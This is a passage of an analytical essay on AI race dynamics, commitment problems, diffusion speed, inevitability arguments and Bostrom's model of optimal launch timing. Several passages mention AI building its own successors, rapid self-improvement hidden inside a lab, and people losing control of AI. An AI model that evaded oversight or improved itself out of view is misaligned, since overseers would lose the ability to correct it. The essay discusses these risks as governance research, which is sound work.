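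The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It also takes an extra risk ε whenever it would have won anyway, which happens in 1/n of cases, so the expected loss is ε/n.

The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams is dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less often from its own corner-cutting, while the benefit of cutting corners is unchanged.

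With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the danger because teams can tell when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to neglect safety. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take risks when the runner-up is close. If it leads by 0.2 and the enmity between teams (e) is 1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster.

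Neither result holds everywhere. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats several others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge if enmity and the importance of skill are both low. Reducing enmity never increases the risk. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the 60% risk in the table to 20%.

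The model's results do not depend on how long the race lasts. The teams have all the time they need to work out their best choices, and a disaster can still be likely. If the model is roughly right about the incentives, giving competitors time to deliberate is not enough to make them careful.

The model leaves out a great deal. It has a single winner and no regulator, every team knows exactly how much danger its choices create, and precautions only slow a team down. A reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. That is true of everyday reliability, since few customers would pay for a system that constantly fails, but it is less clear that the market would reward protection against a rare catastrophe.

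The result about knowledge implies that secrecy can reduce the pressure to gamble, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also interfere with the trust needed for an agreement to end a race.

### Why fast shifts in power break agreements

Rivals have a strong reason to make a deal, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning a war over territory worth 1, and the war would destroy 10% of its value. The state can expect 0.63 from fighting and its opponent can expect 0.27. Any division that gives each more than this is better for both. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states sometimes fight anyway.

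One common explanation for war is that states misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell thinks such misjudgments matter but can't explain every war. As Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, it became less willing to accommodate him.

His other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise would be worthless once the balance of power had shifted. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

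Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. The same mechanism appears in models of coups and civil wars, so it could also operate inside a country. AI is a good example of something that affects future bargaining power, because a state that gave up computer chips or data centres in a deal might have to negotiate from a weaker position from then on.

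A simplified calculation, which is not Powell's own formula, shows why speed matters. Two states share an income of 1 each year. The declining state would win a war with probability p, and a war would permanently destroy a fraction d of the income. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the state cares about the future. This year its rival can offer it at most the entire income. From next year the rival will pay only enough to prevent a war, which depends on next year's balance of power. The declining state breaks the deal if

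p(now) × (1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ × p(next) × (1 − d)

If δ = 0.9, d = 0.1, and p falls from 0.7 to 0.3 within one year, fighting is worth 0.63 and the best possible deal is worth 0.343, so the state fights even though its rival offers it everything this year. If the same fall takes ten equal yearly steps, fighting is worth 0.63 at the first step but the deal is worth 0.635, so the state prefers the deal, as it does at every later step. With these numbers, the fall must take at least nine equal yearly steps to avoid a fight.

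Meeting more often wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be less income to hand over between meetings. It would help if the rising state could bind itself, for example by letting inspectors into its data centres or sharing control of them. Clarke and Whittlestone mention that AI might help states write better commitment contracts.

The outcome also depends on how much a war would destroy. If it would destroy 90% of the income, as a nuclear war might, the deal holds even with the one-year fall, because fighting is worth only 0.07 and the deal is worth 0.127. Nuclear weapons could therefore keep a sudden shift in AI capability from leading to open war. They might do less to prevent sabotage or cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, which would harm the attacker much less as long as the conflict doesn't escalate.

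Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that existing commitment-problem explanations of war are incomplete because they don't show how fighting could resolve the problem and lead back to peace. War can also start without a rapid shift. Powell describes how a state may attack because paying for deterrence forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

### Who could influence a fast transition

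Ngo's guess that a faster, more concentrated transition would be easier to influence does not specify who would find it easier. He presumably meant people working on AI safety, since in the passage that AI Impacts quotes he is discussing whether that work is worthwhile.

He is probably right about some of them. If two or three companies control the most capable systems, a researcher who persuades one chief executive can change safety practices that affect most of the world. Regulators could also watch three companies more easily than three thousand, at least if the companies didn't become more powerful than the regulators. In most versions of the race model, the danger is also lower when there are fewer competitors.

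If a small group were in control, AI-driven change would be harder for almost everyone else to steer. Workers lose influence if employers no longer need them. A voter in a country without a frontier developer has no say in who runs the leading companies or the governments that oversee them. Future people would depend entirely on the judgement of whoever was in charge. A small group is also an easier target for people with bad intentions, who could lobby one chief executive or try to replace her.

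The commitment problem is another objection to Ngo's suggestion, because when power concentrates quickly, the losing side has a reason to attack or to abandon an agreement. A fast transition might be easier to influence if the leading group gave others an enforceable share of control early, but it would have to do this while its rivals were still strong enough to enforce the bargain.

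## The view that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They reject the forecast of faster change behind much of the worry about speed. If they are right, voters, courts and regulators would have about as much time to respond as they had with electricity or the internet.

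When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They still allow for large effects, since they count electricity as a normal technology and think AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also says the effects of AI would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Neither a breakthrough model nor a disappointing one is therefore evidence for or against this forecast. Testing it requires measuring how fast work and institutions change.

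### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to a changed society into four stages. The software examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
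| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, costly errors, unwritten knowledge inside organisations |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn, change habits and discover the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Changes to organisations, jobs and laws, which often need collective agreement |

Progress in methods is the stage that matters least to their forecast, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use. They also doubt that methods are improving as fast as they seem to be. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

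Turning a method into a product can take much longer than inventing the method. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That loop took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers had to expand each round cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries to need their own version of this loop, since much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down.

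AI has long been able to transcribe a conversation between a doctor and a patient, but Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* describes how even this simple use had problems, because the software sometimes invented things nobody had said.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, the release of a product, from diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, governments and households. A company can deploy a working product to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

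Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it can require many parties to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known.

### How long electric motors took

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Electric motors were an obvious improvement, but an owner gained little by replacing the engine with a motor and changing nothing else.

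The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged them in the order of production. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling the process and new jobs. Workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to hire and train differently. Firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this case from the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts the delay at about 50 years, counting from the invention of the motor.

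AI should avoid some of these delays. It runs on computers and networks that most firms already have, and a law firm can change how it drafts contracts without constructing a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think the harder parts remain, including redesigning jobs and reforming rules. The case that AI will take decades to spread therefore depends on how much of the 40 years was spent on reorganising work and how much on construction, which one example can't settle.

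### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

Economists have another reason to expect gradual change. Suppose a project consists of steps that people must complete one after another. AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
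|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI does half the work of progress, making it another ten times better barely raises the overall pace, because the other half still takes as long as before. To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work, even if it did its share instantly.

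The formula assumes that people freed from the automated steps can't speed up the remaining steps. Sometimes they can, as when lawyers who no longer draft contracts have more time for negotiation. But extra staff can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Prices can have a similar effect. When machines make a product cheaply, people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it, while work that machines can't do becomes relatively expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect automated tasks to lose much of their value and people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Further improvements to the automated tasks would then add less and less to the economy.

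AI may also speed up steps that are not the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that it helps with parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or some other outside constraint causes the delay. In law, opposing sides may use AI to produce more work for each other.

The early history of railways fits the bottleneck argument well. Trains carried goods over long distances but not from the station to the farm, so they increased the demand for horses, as Roots of Progress describes. But horses lost most of their work later, once trucks and tractors could do the remaining tasks. The same reasoning applies to people, as in the last row of the table. Bottlenecks slow the economy only while there are necessary tasks that AI can't do faster, so AI that can do 100% of tasks would change the economy much more than AI that can do 99%.

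### More time to adapt, and how to use it

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will see most problems on a small scale before the technology is widespread. A hospital can try a diagnostic tool on a few wards. An insurer can refuse to cover it, and a court can hold a doctor liable for relying on it. Each of these gives people a chance to fix problems without controlling the pace of AI research.

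Slow diffusion would probably also make shifts in power more gradual, which makes agreements between rivals easier to keep. A slow spread alone would not prevent people from losing influence as firms and governments automate, because that loss could happen over decades, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think governments should use the extra time to predict the effects of AI in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions about AI in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

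Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares this with nonproliferation, which restricts who can build or obtain dangerous AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI, however, are well known. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict these models too, and add controls as training became cheaper.

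Resilience would spread the defences more widely:

- In computer security, governments and companies could pay researchers to report flaws, and use AI to test the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids.
- Against biological attacks, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could take down major websites. In response, developers made browsers and operating systems safer, and defenders adopted the same automated tools that attackers could use to find flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

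They don't reject every restriction. They think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and regard US limits on chip exports as a modest intervention. A reviewer on Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, adds that their case against early laws on catastrophic risk does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Resilience would be hard to achieve, though, because it requires many agencies and organisations to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the US federal government is bad at this. Their own theory also implies that the weakest defenders, such as schools and small hospitals, will adapt slowly. If attackers get a new capability within months and hospitals need years to prepare for it, resilience will come too late for some of them. In that case, briefly restricting access to the capability while investing in defence would work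 better than doing either alone.

### Effects that may not wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can do harm with AI without the slow reorganisation that firms need to benefit from it. One competent group could attack a power grid while most firms were still deciding whether to buy the software. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence about wages and jobs but much weaker evidence about sabotage. This is why the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), could accept their account of the economy but not of the risks.

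Armies may be an intermediate case. Retraining soldiers and buying equipment is slow, but a government can order its army to adopt a technology without waiting for consumer demand. If one large state did this quickly, it could alarm its rivals while AI was still only a convenience in most offices.

Frontier developers have even fewer obstacles, because they know the technology best and can start using a new model the day they finish it. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a report from early 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code used to develop the company's future models. Code is only one part of research, so this doesn't mean research was going several times faster. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

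Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't overcome outside limits by improving its own design. They also doubt that AI can yet do the research needed to improve itself, and in August 2026 they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not do open-ended AI research. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively. Their claim that risks arise from deployment is less reassuring when AI is deployed inside the laboratory, where few outsiders can see how it is used.

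AI might also do much of the work of adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a capable AI system might study how a company operates, write the missing software and train the staff. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that change slowly. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that it faces strict speed limits.

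It is unclear how close AI is to doing this. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. If people wrote much of that prompt, they had already done a good part of the job. The researchers still considered the project further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

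However capable the agents became, they couldn't give themselves medical licences or finish a five-year trial in one year. But people can change the rules that set these limits, and a government that feared falling behind might do so. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to the technology "and should be", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Their forecast therefore depends partly on people keeping safeguards that they have competitive reasons to drop.

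The gradual effects seen so far are weak evidence for either view, because both allow for a slow start. Thompson points to average economic growth and US unemployment below 5%, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI normal.

### What they agree on with the *AI 2027* team

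*AI 2027* appeared in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, and its writers expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

Much of it depends on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, when AI automates one part of a process, such as AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, and people will probably move to other tasks. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal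 at all. Strong AGI could move to new tasks better than people could, so the remaining bottlenecks would no longer protect human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think building strong AGI would take a long feedback loop with the real world, much as self-driving cars did. The *AI 2027* team think automated research could get there much faster. At the time, three team members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, all later than the year in their scenario's title.

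The two groups found it easier to agree on policy. Both regard alignment as unsolved and think developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it lets defenders use AI and helps people learn about its weaknesses.

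Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they agree that rapid improvement hidden inside a company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because nobody outside could oversee it or coordinate a response. Both groups want companies to quickly publish information about capabilities and safety incidents. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government, even on measures both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing.

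## The view that trying to slow down does more harm than good

Much of the debate so far assumes that people could slow AI down if they agreed to, and that they would mostly lose profit and convenience by doing so. Some critics reply that nobody steers a large technological transition, so the effort is wasted. Others reply that slowing down could work, but that people would die because of it. Writers sometimes combine these replies, but the two conflict, because a delay can cause deaths only if someone is able to delay AI.

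### Did anyone steer the earlier transitions?

In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people living today. Even if he knew how important industry would become, it is hard to say what he should have done. Garfinkel thinks the same is true of people who did early work on the wheel, steel or electricity.

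The Englishman lacked leverage, which Garfinkel defines as being able to influence something that could go either way and whose result would stay foreseeably good or bad far into the future. Garfinkel finds few past decisions whose effects lasted even for centuries, apart from choices about the major religions, and fewer still where people could have known in advance which choice was better.

This standard is demanding because it requires the Englishman to foresee effects more than 200 years ahead. People can also steer over shorter periods, as British lawmakers did when they limited child labour in factories. Garfinkel still thought work on AI safety and governance was more promising than most alternatives, partly because fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with the very long term in mind.

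The objection from AI Impacts that civilisation may have survived without much deliberate steering also relies on these earlier transitions. But the technologies of those periods could not kill everyone, so civilisation's survival then is weak evidence that it would survive technologies that can.

### From simultaneous invention to inevitability

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, goes much further. In *The future of AI is already written*, it claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

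The main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day. The writer Kevin Kelly adds in *Progression of the Inevitable* that at least three other people had built working telephones years earlier. One of them, Antonio Meucci, was unable to renew his patent in 1874, partly because he was poor. The argument for inevitability then runs:

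1. Once the necessary parts and knowledge exist, several people can make the next invention.
2. If one of them stops, another will make it instead.
3. A firm or state that refuses to use the invention will lose to one that uses it.
4. So nobody's refusal changes where society ends up.

Mechanize also cites societies that had no contact with each other. After some 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had intensive farming, bureaucratic states and monumental buildings.

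Simultaneous invention shows that stopping Bell would not have stopped the telephone, but not that a rule binding every inventor would have failed. The evidence is also selective, because a list of things that people invented twice can't include anything that nobody pursued.

Mechanize itself raises two apparent counterexamples: countries stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly ended its use of nuclear power. A defender of inevitability could answer that countries gave up little by banning human cloning, which earns little money and wins no wars, but would lose a great deal by giving up AI. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend mostly on competition, so the argument would fail if rivals could make and enforce an agreement.

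An invention can also be inevitable while its timing and uses are not. The Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled carts when the Spanish arrived in 1519. They might have developed both eventually, but the Spanish, helped by local allies and smallpox, conquered them within about two years. Radio reached democracies and dictatorships at about the same time, but their governments used it very differently.

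Mechanize accepts that barriers can delay a technology, and delay is mostly what people who worry about speed want. Ten extra years might be enough to agree on who controls an automated army. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can also influence which technologies come first, for example by developing defences before the weapons they protect against. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Mechanize ignores how human cooperation itself could change. Humanity is not well coordinated now, but he thinks coordination is improving and that a better coordinated civilisation could choose its path.

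Even if all this is wrong, inevitability is no reason to hurry. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller mostly agrees that technology shapes society, but points out that Mechanize spends only a paragraph and a half on why a highly automated world would be good, and gives no evidence. If such a world were both inevitable and dangerous, people would have more reason to prepare for it.

### The people who die in the meantime

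About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, a great many people would die because of a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much risk would be worth taking to save them. Bostrom takes the danger seriously, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* was for years the main work on catastrophic AI accidents.

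Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone still dies, of old age and disease. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, which people can safely decline to play. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it she will probably die within months. She could wait for a better surgeon, but she might die first.

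Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let P be the chance that it kills everyone, L0 the average number of years people have left without it, and L1 the number they would have if it went well. Launching gives a higher life expectancy if

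(1 − P) × L1 > L0

Bostrom sets L0 at 40, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30). He sets L1 at 1,400, because people would live that long on average if medicine kept their yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old. With these values, launching is better than never launching if P is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would practically end ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The other is that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%.

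The formula also depends only on the average years of life per person. A plan certain to kill 97 people out of every 100 would pass, because the three survivors would live 1,400 years each, or 42 years per original person. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain. Bostrom's later models partly deal with this by giving less weight to years added to a life that is already long.

### How long a wait is worth it

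Very few people face a choice between launching today and never launching. They could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction each year. People keep dying at a rate m0 of 1/40 a year until the launch, and at a rate m1 of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is

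t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

When the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
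| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under the formula, another year of waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the chance of disaster by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses out on a successful launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19% if research cuts it by a tenth each year, or to about 3% if research halves it each year.

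A short delay can therefore be extremely valuable. Suppose the risk is 50% now and halves every year. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years. If the launch is delayed by 3.9 years, about 9% of people die before it, but the risk falls to about 3% and life expectancy rises to about 1,230 years. Both life expectancies are far above 40 years, so the 97% limit doesn't help choose between the two options.

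Other assumptions change the best delay but not the general pattern. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. A 3% discount rate lengthens it to 11.3 years. The delay drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, and rises to 8.4 if people also care less about each additional year.

The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, sick or very poor has less to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer for better odds. Bostrom thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour an earlier date.

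His final advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In his model, the fastest progress lasts from a few weeks to some months, and progress stays fairly fast for about another year before slowing down. The best pause is therefore often a few months or years. He also recommends tying the launch date to safety tests, so that developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

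Bostrom thus favours slowing down, but only once a system is finished. That could be the hardest time to stop, since the company would be giving up enormous profits and perhaps its lead. There is also less reason to rush towards a finished system if studying it produces a smaller burst of safety progress than he expects.

### What the calculation leaves out

Counting future people changes the answer. Suppose each person alive today would be followed by 100 others who each live 73 years, and suppose superintelligence affects these later lives only if it causes extinction. Launching is then better than never launching only if P is below about 16%. With 10,000 successors per person, the limit falls to about 0.2%.

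Even without AI, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could prevent these successors from ever living. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs such background dangers against the one-off danger of launching AGI. He was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles. A chief executive who wanted to live for centuries might launch at a risk that someone who cared about later generations would find unacceptable.

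Some outcomes could also be worse than death. A ruler with obedient AI systems might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, even if alignment were solved. If there is a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life are good, the limit on P falls from 97% to 77%. If that outcome is ten times as bad, launching is worse than never launching even when P is zero.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying than they now face in under ten years. AI tools built for medical research could bring such treatments closer, so slowing down the most dangerous systems wouldn't necessarily mean giving them up.

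In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that anyone seeking the best date overall must consider factors he leaves out. Critics have still read the paper as a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls accelerationism (the view that AI should advance faster) abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has fewer years left than the average person in Bostrom's model and would lose more by waiting, but his main worry is that AI will kill him before he is 65.

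### How a pause could backfire

Even when a delay would be good in theory, an attempt to bring it about could make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including these:

- A pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause when it would help.
- Development moves to less careful countries, or into military projects that the rules exempt.
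- Computer chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends.
- Governments build a system of surveillance and control to enforce the pause, and keep it.
- A temporary pause becomes a permanent ban that nobody formally decided on.

He is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. Governments could impose a longer pause, but it would be more likely to last too long or drive work into the military. A worldwide ban could close some of these loopholes, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

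Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and one could easily write a similar list about racing ahead. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. For example, a fixed end date would make a permanent ban less likely, and limits on training hardware would reduce the sudden jump when the pause ends.

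### Why adopting AI gradually can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model how quickly different sectors of the economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity growth but might turn out to be very harmful. The best adoption path in their model is gradual and usually convex, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up.

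A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows why. Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, adopting it everywhere brings a gain of 10 in the first year and 100 after that. If it is harmful, people find out after a year but can't remove it, and they lose 200. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 200 = 48 on average. Waiting a year to find out is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, because people can avoid the harmful version.

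If they could remove it after a year and lose only 20, adopting now would be worth 84, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is better in the original example because the damage is hard to reverse and people will know more later.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody knows at first whether the technology will prove disastrous, but people learn more as time passes.
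- Some sectors that adopt it may be unable to go back.
- The technology keeps improving even while most sectors wait, so late adopters get a better version.
- The damage is larger when the technology is more productive.

Under these conditions, faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. If the damage is large and proportional to productivity, a technology that improves quickly will do more harm by the time people discover it is dangerous. This is almost the reverse of the usual argument that people should adopt a very promising technology quickly.

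Private firms would probably adopt AI too fast, because they receive the profits but pay for only part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector would help, but usually not enough, since some uses are much more dangerous than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a proposal that, for this reason, combines a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

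The assumption about learning is the easiest to dispute. If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn very little by waiting. Joshua Gans, another economist, argues in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* for small-scale experiments instead of a pause on development. In the simplified example, a trial in 1% of the economy would be worth about 79.7, almost as much as learning the answer without any loss. Small trials work well for something like a medical chatbot, but they would be much less reassuring for an engineered virus that could spread from a single laboratory.

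Another difference is that Acemoglu and Lensman model how fast firms should adopt a technology, while Bostrom models when to launch a system that might kill everyone or end ageing. Their advice is compatible with his suggestion to develop AI quickly and deploy it slowly. But limits on using AI in hospitals or banks would give little protection against a system that became dangerous inside the company that built it.

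## How fast could the change be?

How fast AI would change the world affects how long a delay would be worthwhile and whether voters and rival governments would have time to respond. Estimates range from a few years to many decades. Some are based on economic history and others on what AI systems can do now.

### Growth modes

Anything that grows at a steady rate has a constant doubling time, which is the time it takes to double. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three growth modes, meaning long stretches of history with roughly steady growth, described the estimates well. In one of his fits they had these doubling times:

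| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century and double output in days.

Hanson adapted a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined modern output figures to older population estimates. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so the early figures are mostly guesses about how many people were alive. Because output grew only a few hundred-fold in each mode, a tenfold error in the starting population could make the foraging doubling time about 70% longer. It would still be hundreds of times longer than the farming doubling time.

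The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is harder to accept, because it means growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson's post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave 15 years instead, and growth of 3% a year gives 23. If the next jump in the growth rate were as large as the one from farming to industry, the new doubling time would be about 16 days starting from 6.3 years, three months starting from 15 years, or seven months starting from 23 years. Even at the slowest of these rates, world output would grow to about eleven times its size in two years.

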